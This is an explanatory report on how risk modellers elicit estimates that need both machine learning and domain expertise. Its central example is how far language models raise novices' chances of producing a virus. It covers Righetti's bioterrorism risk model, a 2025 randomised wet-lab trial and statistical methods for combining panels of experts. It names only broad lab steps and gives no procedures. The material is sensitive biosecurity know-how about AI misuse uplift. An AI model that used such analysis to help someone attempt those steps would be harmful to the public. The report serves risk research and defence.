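# Eliciting AI risk estimates that need both machine learning and domain expertise

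## What a cross-domain estimate is and why no single field can give it

A risk model is a calculation that breaks a feared event into steps and puts a number on each. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the method in the mid-twentieth century, and a small group of researchers now applies it to the harm that people might do with artificial intelligence (AI), above all with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some of the numbers in these risk models are cross-domain estimates, meaning that they depend on two bodies of knowledge at once. One example is the chance that a person without laboratory training could produce a virus with a language model's guidance. Estimating that chance requires knowledge of both virology and machine learning, which few people have.

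### Risk models and how experts fill them in

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) treat risk as the product of three terms: how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. Analysts then split these terms further into uncertain quantities called nodes. A model of cyberattacks, for instance, has nodes for the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works, and the damage from a successful attack.

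Many nodes are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another has already happened. The condition can change the number considerably. For example, one node might be the chance that a would-be attacker succeeds in the laboratory, and the next might be the chance that the same person then escapes detection. People who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable and persistent than average, so the second probability has to apply to them. Using the figure for an average person makes the final risk estimate too low.

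Modellers can take their numbers from records or experiments where these exist, but for unprecedented harms they mostly do not, and test scores for AI models are a poor substitute. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists and concluded that better benchmark scores do not translate directly into harm, because harm also depends on attackers, targets and defences. Modellers therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning people's knowledge into probabilities with stated uncertainty. Experts normally give a best guess and a range, often a 90% credible interval, which the expert thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

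Murray and colleagues run their elicitations under the IDEA protocol. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes it as a modified form of Delphi, an older method in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between. The organisers first recruit a deliberately diverse group. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, then sets out these steps:

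1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a private, anonymous first estimate.
2. Discuss: the organisers show the experts how their answers compare, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, again anonymously.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

The private first round keeps a senior or talkative member from setting everyone else's starting point. The discussion brings out misread questions and facts that only one person had, and nobody has to agree at the end. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The study randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef to eight groups, ran entirely remotely, and concluded that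 the protocol improved the judgements. The result is encouraging, but every question concerned the same reef, and discussion could pool what the members already knew. A second round will not help a group whose answer depends on a fact about AI that none of its members know.

### One node in its place

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly probability that a lone attacker, or a group of at most five, causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model has six parameters:

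- the number of people with the relevant education and money;
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also succeed outside it, without being stopped;
- the yearly rate at which such people try;
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first five give the yearly probability, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. Righetti runs the calculation separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and for everyone else.

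The relevant node here is the share of STEM graduates who could make the virus. Righetti estimates it at about 1% today, with a 90% credible interval from 0.1% to 4%, and assumes it rises to about 11% in a scenario where AI coaching works. The scenario includes a hypothetical randomised trial in early 2026 that gives 100 STEM graduates three months, a basic laboratory and $100,000. Graduates with the best current AI models succeed 10 percentage points more often than those with only the web and models of 2023 quality. AI also helps with planning an attack, to a standard that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. Righetti estimates that under these assumptions the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (interval 0.15% to roughly 13%), and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

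These totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the values together, repeats this 100,000 times, and reports the middle and the edges of the results. Multiplying the rounded table entries within each group and then adding the three groups therefore gives approximately, but not exactly, the same totals. In the table below, arrows show what changes in the AI scenario, and the last row is the product of the rows above it.

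| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would then succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

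The last row sums to about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to the totals Righetti reports. His summary tables label the third row as the share who "would still be caught", but his detailed section gives the same figures as success rates. Taken literally, the label would imply a risk of about 2.7% a year in the AI scenario, far from the total he reports.

The two scenarios differ at more than one node. Righetti also doubles the success rate of the doctoral biologists, raises that of the general public tenfold, and doubles the rate at which people without doctorates try, arguing that more people will try if they think they can succeed. If only the graduates' success rate rises, from 1% to 11%, the same arithmetic gives about 0.47% a year. So the change at the laboratory node alone roughly triples the risk, and the rest of the sevenfold increase comes from the other assumptions, including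 one about motive.

Eleven reviewers then gave their own estimates. Six were subject-matter experts and five were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions across many subjects. The median of all eleven rose from 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). The median of the six experts alone rose from 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%). Righetti charts the superforecasters' totals but does not give the figures. He says their median range for how often STEM graduates would try was about three times as high as his.

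The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's own, but this is weaker support than it seems because they had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Individual reviewers also disagreed widely, and in several cases their intervals did not overlap. Only one of the six experts built AI systems for a living, but this mattered less than it might have because the scenario specified what the AI could do and the reviewers only had to work out the consequences.

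### What a person would have to know

Without the stipulation, somebody has to estimate the share of STEM graduates who would succeed using a particular AI model. That person would need to know what the model can do, how a novice would use it, what the laboratory work requires, and where beginners go wrong.

Machine learning specialists know the first of these best. They know how a model scores on tests, how it behaves when its developer removes the refusals, and how quickly its successors are likely to improve. Domain experts, here virologists and biosecurity specialists, mostly have to guess, and there is evidence that they expect capabilities later than they arrive. Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's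 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, both groups expected certain risk-increasing capabilities to take until 2030. Language models reached some of them within months of the survey.

Virologists are the experts on how much skill the laboratory work requires, but they disagree about it. The experts Righetti interviewed ranged from those who thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty to those who thought most novices could manage with online resources. Much of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put in writing. A machine learning researcher can add little to that dispute and can easily misread the evidence. For example, language models now answer questions that virologists wrote to be obscure to outsiders. This could mean that the models have learned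 the hard part of laboratory work, or that the questions never tested it.

Virologists also know something about where beginners fail, because they train students. But those students are selected and supervised, unlike an amateur working alone. Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well non-experts perform laboratory work, though a 2025 trial has since provided some evidence.

Neither machine learning experts nor domain experts know how a novice would use the model, including whether they would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, or keep going after the third failure. Persistence alone greatly changes the chance of success. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median respondent gave STEM graduates without AI a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort and 7% after twelve. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in one month, about a third would last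 three months and only 8% would last a year. If these figures are right, most of the few successes today would come from the small share of people who persist, and a model that helped only them would change little.

This also exposes a weakness in Righetti's own scenario. He carries the ten points from the imagined trial directly into the risk model, although the trial pays participants to work for three months and, by his estimate, most real attackers would have given up by then. The AI model might make up for that by keeping people motivated, or by helping the persistent ones far more. Whether it would depends on how novices work with AI, which neither profession has studied for long.

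### A test for a cross-domain node

Elicitation across fields is slow and expensive, so it helps to know which estimates need it. A practical test is whether a specialist in either field would have to guess at a fact from the other field that changes the answer by a large factor. If the guess would move the result by less than the width of the interval the specialist would give anyway, that specialist can make the estimate alone.

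The share of STEM graduates who could make a virus with AI help is a cross-domain estimate. A virologist has to guess what the model can do, and the experts' own risk estimates depend heavily on that. The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if language models could do certain things, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A machine learning researcher doesn't know what share of graduates would succeed without AI. Righetti's interval for that share runs from one in a thousand to one in twenty-five, a factor of forty.

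A cyber node with the same structure is the chance that an unskilled attacker completes one step of an attack on a defended network with a given model's help. A specialist in offensive security knows how defenders react to that step but may not know whether the model can carry it out or only explain it. An explanation alone may barely change the attacker's chances, but if the model can carry out the step, those chances depend mainly on how good the model is. The machine learning specialist knows the model's test scores, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, mostly come from controlled and simplified conditions, whereas a real network has people who respond to attacks. Uplift is the change in a person's chance of success caused by access to an AI model, compared with other tools. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether even superforecasters can usefully estimate it for a single step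 of an attack.

The number of STEM graduates with enough money to attempt an attack fails the test. Righetti builds his figure of 20 million from degree statistics and wealth surveys, rates the evidence as high, and gives an interval from 10 to 40 million. A better understanding of virology or of language models would hardly shift it. (If AI made the equipment much cheaper, it would, and the node would have to be looked at again.)

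A node can be very uncertain without being cross-domain. The rate at which STEM graduates attempt such an attack is far more uncertain than the number of graduates, and its interval spans a factor of a hundred. But in the scenario without AI, estimating that rate requires only expertise in terrorism. The same node becomes cross-domain in the AI scenario, because someone must also judge how much a capable assistant would embolden people who would otherwise not have tried.

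For nodes that pass, the obvious answer is to ask people who know both fields. The workshop that Jackson and colleagues report considered such people necessary for meaningful estimates and also very rare. Murray and colleagues found so few that they experimented with language models as estimators. There are four main ways of making do with the specialists who exist:

- Sequential conditioning asks machine learning experts how likely each level of AI capability is, asks domain experts what would follow from each level, and then multiplies and sums the answers.
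- A mixed panel brings people from several fields together and has every one of them estimate the same node.
- Paired elicitation has one machine learning expert and one domain expert work out a single estimate between them.
- Briefing by outsiders lets specialists from the missing field inform a panel and answer its questions, while only the panel's own estimates count.

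## A test case: can a novice with a language model do laboratory work?

There is now a direct measurement of one cross-domain node, the share of novices who can do the laboratory work involved in making a virus, with and without a language model's help. Specialists had argued about that share for years, mostly over tacit knowledge. In 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, measured it by giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. The measurement covers only the language models of one summer.

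### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who expect novices to fail argue mainly from the history of weapons programmes. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed American weapon designers. They argued that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on judgement passed from person to person that the ability could die out if a generation stopped practising it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) made a similar case for biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The Soviet programme had ample money and staff, yet it struggled to move a working process from one site to another even when the new site had the written procedures. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and worked for several years but never produced an effective biological weapon.

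*Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (Vogel, 2013) examines a virus that American researchers built in 2002 from its published genetic sequence. Vogel found that the laboratory relied on manual skills its members had developed over years, which their publication did not convey. Many commentators had taken the work as proof that anyone could follow the published method. If she is right, a language model changes little, because it is one more source of written instructions.

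Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND. They pointed to people without formal training who had completed difficult technical work, including a Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives before his attacks in 2011. They also listed what a person must get right to make a virus, and concluded that three models released in 2024 could already explain it accurately enough to guide a user.

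In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, objected in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure without missing steps, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that the expert judgement needed for such a diagnosis is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it and that the basic skills are common. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms.

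Those figures are weaker evidence about a lone amateur than they look, since nearly all of these people had teachers and a working laboratory. A sceptic can similarly object to Brent and McKelvey that explosives do not have to be kept alive, and that a correct description of a step does not show that a beginner can carry it out. But the historical cases may also be weak evidence that an amateur would fail, because state programmes were trying to produce weapons reliably and in quantity, and an amateur might need only one small batch to work once.

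### What each view predicts

The public debate has two sides but includes three different predictions about the node, because critics of the tacit knowledge barrier tend to use two arguments. One is that basic laboratory skill is easy to pick up, in which case many novices should succeed with the web alone and a model can add little. The other is that the skill is hard to acquire but a model can coach people through it, in which case few should succeed with the web alone and many more with a model. An experiment would separate these two arguments.

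| View | Success without a model | Success with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing does not transfer laboratory skill | Very low | Very low |
| Beginners pick up the skill quickly | High | Slightly higher |
| The skill is hard, but a model can coach people past it | Very low | Much higher |

An experiment therefore has to measure the success rate both with and without a model. A finding that models make no difference fits either of the first two rows of the table, and only the success rate without a model can distinguish them.

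The kind of tacit knowledge also matters. Jia and colleagues draw on a taxonomy that distinguishes knowledge experts could write down but usually don't, physical skill, and knowledge spread across a team. A language model trained on enough text could plausibly supply the unwritten tips, but it is harder to see how text could teach manual skill. So even someone who thinks tacit knowledge is a barrier might expect models to help with planning and troubleshooting, and to help least with delicate manual work. The trial results went against that expectation.

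### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors, and Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. The team consulted the Forum on the trial's design, but the Forum had no authority over it.

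Four in five participants were undergraduates, about half studied a biological science, and all came from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with language models and the web, and 76 to a group with the web alone.

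Participants then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no procedures. Participants had to decide what to do and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but they could not ask another person for help or study the tasks at home. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial. These models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

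Three core tasks represented the steps in producing a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

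### The results

Five of the 76 people with only the web completed the core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with models (5.2%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The table gives the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the intervals that Hong and colleagues calculated. A ratio above 1 means the model group did better.

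| | Web alone | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

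The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result. People with models finished it about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts, compared with four without models. Among the 64 people in each group who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference by the trial's own test. But that test could detect only an effect in the models' favour, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks, so one significant result is suggestive at best.

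Language models also seem to have helped people get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group got that far. These comparisons are weaker evidence than 22 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A statistical model of how far each person got, fitted separately to each task, gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that language models helped.

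### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance strongly affected the headline figures. Three more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.4.

The trial does count against a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the web to 6.9 points in favour of models. The team chose the number of participants assuming that success would rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast before the trial was 12% success without models and 27% with them. Even the ten-point gain in Righetti's imagined AI scenario lies outside the interval, although his hypothetical trial gave science graduates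 three months.

The result is much less precise as a ratio, with an interval running from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling at the laboratory node doubles the final risk estimate. A modeller also has to decide whether to apply the difference or the ratio to a new baseline. Adding 6.9 points to Righetti's baseline of 1% for science graduates would raise it to 7.9%, whereas multiplying it by the upper limit of the ratio would raise it only to 2.6%. The trial doesn't show which is right, because it measured a single population with a single baseline.

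To get a sharper estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that the more frequent successes in pipetting and cell culture inform the estimates for the other tasks. The model gives a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). They did not plan this analysis in advance. The raw count for the core sequence also shows a slight difference in the opposite direction, so anyone who uses 1.32 in a risk model is assuming that help with single tasks carries over to the whole sequence.

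Multiplying success rates as if cloning and virus production were independent would underestimate the number of participants who completed every task by a factor of two or three. This is the problem of conditional probabilities again. Even after allowing for the fact that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, the calculation gives about two people in each group, whereas the actual numbers were five and four. The same capable people tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production, and people with higher scores on a reasoning test also did better at cell culture.

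### Why the models helped so little

The sceptics best predicted the main result, which was that few novices succeeded, with or without a model. But the pattern across tasks does not fit their explanation. Cell culture is a classic example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, by practising sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Yet more than half of the group without models managed it in eight weeks with no teacher. Cloning involves far more desk work, where written advice ought to help most, but fewer than one in five novices in either group succeeded. The models' clearest benefit was in cell culture, and the trial detected no benefit in cloning.

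*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) explains part of this by re-examining the cloning task using the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 had requested materials. Judging by what they used in their last attempt, 27 of them had chosen the wrong components and another four the wrong approach. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which made most of the failures appear to have happened at the bench, but many of the 56 had requested a range of components that merely included the right ones.

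Thirty-one people went wrong in planning and 17 at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND blame much of the planning failure on the models, which frequently gave wrong advice. The other group's results support this explanation. Fourteen people with only the web completed the same task, so the models' advice was probably no better overall than what a novice could find unaided. The 41% overstates novices' bench skill, though, because people who planned well were probably more capable in other ways.

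Some of the problem lay with the users. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do the work teaches things that text does not. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. In the model group, neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of images uploaded predicted who would succeed at cell culture.

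### Written tests and a smaller bench trial

Models of the same generation look far more useful for biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult written and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the web alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts working without them on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores. The interval lies just above the one that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, which ends at 2.62. The contrast is large, although Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured accuracy and Hong and colleagues measured completed work.

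The written study also has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the short written and multiple-choice questions. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better. A few participants also found some of the questions online. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but they are a reason not to treat 4.16 as precise.

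The models alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices missed some of the models' ability even when they only had to write down an answer. In a laboratory, the novice must also notice when the advice is wrong, describe what has happened in the dish, and do the work by hand. Experts write most biology tests in technical language, and a beginner may not know enough to ask the question that would get the right answer. A test score therefore measures how much the model could help someone who already knows what to ask.

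An earlier study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience and gave them a harmless three-day laboratory task. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the web. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so the success rates do not measure how often novices would succeed without that help.

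The pilot is more useful for its practical advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise there is no room for improvement. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but almost nobody could complete it with AI either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would have produced more usable data than a single pass or fail.

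### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable bench trial with models released after the summer of 2025. The evidence about newer models is indirect, but most of it suggests that they would help novices more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that made participants fail the cloning task, and that they handle badly written requests better. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer provide any information about the newest models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions, which researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, describes a test closer to daily laboratory practice, with 100 routine tasks in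 interpreting raw experimental data. All three studies assess the quality of a model's answers, and none shows what a beginner would do with them.

The figures from the cloning task give a rough estimate of the gain from better advice. If all 60 people who started the task had had a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and the model group's success rate would have doubled from 16% to 32%. If completion of the whole core sequence rose in proportion, it would go from 5% to about 11%. This estimate is probably too high, for the reason already given about the 41%. But it also assumes no improvement on the other two tasks, and a better model might help with those as well. Without improvement in virus production, the completion rate could not exceed 18%, the share of the model group that succeeded at that task.

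Forecasters expect less than this in the near term. Parry and colleagues report that, after forecasters had seen the 2025 result, their median prediction for the model group in a repeat of the trial was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. The forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published the reanalysis, so the 2026 figure may be too low.

### From the trial to the node

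A modeller cannot copy 5.2% directly into a risk model, because the trial made several things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to avoid attention. The tasks were separate, so a participant who failed to assemble DNA could still attempt virus production with DNA that staff supplied. The virus was also relatively simple to make. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project.

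Other conditions made success less likely. The participants had 156 hours in all and could not work on the tasks at other times. It took until day 45 for half of the group without models to complete cell culture, so a trial longer than eight weeks would almost certainly have produced more successes. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed also expected persistence to make success much more likely. It is unknown whether a model matters more or less to someone who keeps going for a year. It could save months of trial and error, or mostly speed up what a persistent person would have worked out anyway.

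The average effect may also obscure effects on the people who matter most for risk. Real attackers would be a small, self-selected group, and a model that didn't help the typical undergraduate might still enable the most determined one in twenty to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that models helped more, such as people with prior experience or higher reasoning scores, and found none. But they could run that analysis only for cell culture, because too few people had completed the harder tasks.

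The trial offers almost no evidence about people with training. Models might help them more than novices, because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, or less, because they already know most of what a model could tell them. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report covers ordinary research, where AI may help most with reading and analysis, and doesn't measure whether a trained person could use a model to complete work they couldn't do before.

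Before the trial, specialists could not agree even on how many novices would succeed with the web alone, and estimates of uplift had no common baseline. A modeller can now start from a success rate of about 6% for these tasks under these conditions, apply a modest multiplier for the models of mid-2025, and then adjust openly for time, materials and later models. Each adjustment is still a judgement, and the one for later models will need frequent revision.

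METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs Righetti, proposes running new trials about every six months to keep pace with new models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR regards skilled staff as the main constraint, since most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is easy. A repeat would also need more participants. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% requires about 250 in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

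## Splitting the question between fields

The 2025 trial measured how novices did with the AI models available one summer, but a risk model usually needs their success rate with future models. Sequential conditioning estimates that rate without asking anyone about a field they don't know. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimate can be misleading if the capability levels leave out something that affects success, or if the machine learning experts and the domain experts rely on the same evidence.

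### The calculation

The organisers choose a date and a few capability levels that cover every possibility without overlapping. The machine learning experts estimate the probability of each level at that date, and their probabilities have to sum to 1. The domain experts estimate the chance of success at each level, taking the level as given even if they doubt that any model will reach it. The organisers then multiply the two answers for each level and add up the products. With c for the capability level, the formula is

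P(success) = Σ P(c) × P(success given c), summed over all levels c.

Statisticians call this the law of total probability. In the invented example below, the question is what share of novices would complete a laboratory task with the best model available at the end of next year. The levels in a real elicitation would need much more careful wording than these labels.

| Best available model | Probability of this level | Success at this level | Product |
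|---|---|---|---|
| Answers factual questions | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Diagnoses common failures | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Coaches a beginner through unfamiliar failures | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.110 |

The answer is 11%. Suppose a new model then does better than expected, and the machine learning panel moves its probabilities to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The answer becomes 0.012 + 0.040 + 0.120 = 0.172, or about 17%, and nobody has to consult the virologists again. This is the method's main practical advantage, because AI models change every few months while the difficulty of laboratory work hardly changes.

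The top level contributes 41% of the original answer and 70% of the revised one. The domain experts should therefore spend most of their time on the most capable model, which they also find hardest to imagine.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the domain experts' half of this method to cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage, given an AI model's performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). If the model already exists, its score is known, so nobody has to forecast P(c). The experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the levels that tend to contribute most to the sum.

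Murray and colleagues quote a simpler formula from Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if they do. The formula suits harms that are impossible without the capability. In the example, it would count only the top level and miss 0.065 of the 0.11.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

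The members of each panel will disagree, which a single figure of 0.11 does not show. A Monte Carlo simulation can reveal this disagreement by repeatedly picking one machine learning expert and one domain expert at random and calculating the sum from their numbers. The spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on which experts the organisers ask.

Suppose half of the machine learning panel expects slow progress and gives the three levels probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, while the other half gives 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Half of the domain panel gives success rates of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.15, and the other half gives 0.09, 0.15 and 0.45. The panel averages are the same as before, but there are now four possible answers:

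| | Domain expert with low success rates | Domain expert with high success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning expert who expects slow progress | 0.042 | 0.126 |
| Machine learning expert who expects fast progress | 0.068 | 0.204 |

The average is still 0.11, but the highest answer is nearly five times the lowest. Switching domain experts triples the answer, while switching machine learning experts raises it by about 60%. In this example, evidence about laboratory skill would narrow the range more than a better forecast of AI progress would.

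With real experts, each run also has to draw values from within the chosen expert's ranges. It should raise or lower that expert's three success rates together, because someone who underestimates the difficulty of laboratory work will be too optimistic at every level. Drawing each rate separately lets the errors cancel and makes the final range too narrow. If the simulation above mixed the two sets of success rates at random across the levels, the standard deviation of the answers would fall from 0.062 to 0.044. Murray, Quarks and colleagues keep each expert's answers together by running a separate simulation for every expert and pooling the results.

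A simulation cannot correct input ranges that are too narrow. In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean asked advanced programming students to estimate how long their own projects would take, both as a whole and by subtask. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimates, and splitting the work into subtasks did not eliminate this overconfidence.

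The average stays at 0.11 only if the two panels' errors are unrelated. They could be related if, for example, cheap laboratory automation spreads faster when AI advances faster. If fast progress always came with the high success rates and slow progress with the low ones, only the answers 0.204 and 0.042 would remain, and their average is 0.123.

A similar problem arises when several nodes in a risk model depend on the same AI. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too. They also point out that a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, too many to estimate one by one. Conditioning every node on the same capability level removes much of the difficulty, provided the modeller sums across levels only at the end. Suppose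 an attack has two steps, each with the success rates in the first table. Multiplying the two steps' success rates within each level and then summing gives 0.0188. Multiplying the two overall averages gives 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121, about a third too low.

### What a capability level has to capture

The formula is always correct if "success at this level" means the average over every AI system that might be at that level, weighted by how likely each system is. But a virologist can't work out that average without knowing which systems are likely, and the method is supposed to spare virologists that question. In practice, sequential conditioning therefore relies on a stronger assumption, that once the capability level c is known, no other feature a of the AI changes the probability of success, so P(success given c and a) = P(success given c).

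The assumption fails if two models at the same level differ in how much help a novice can get from them. One model might ask for a photograph when the user's description is vague, while another answers without one. Both could get the same score on a test written by experts. Many participants in the 2025 trial never uploaded an image, so this difference could matter a great deal.

The repair is to add a variable for whether the novice gets usable help. Suppose that at the top level the chance of usable help is 0.4, and that success is 0.6 with it and 0.1 without it. The success rate at that level is then

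0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

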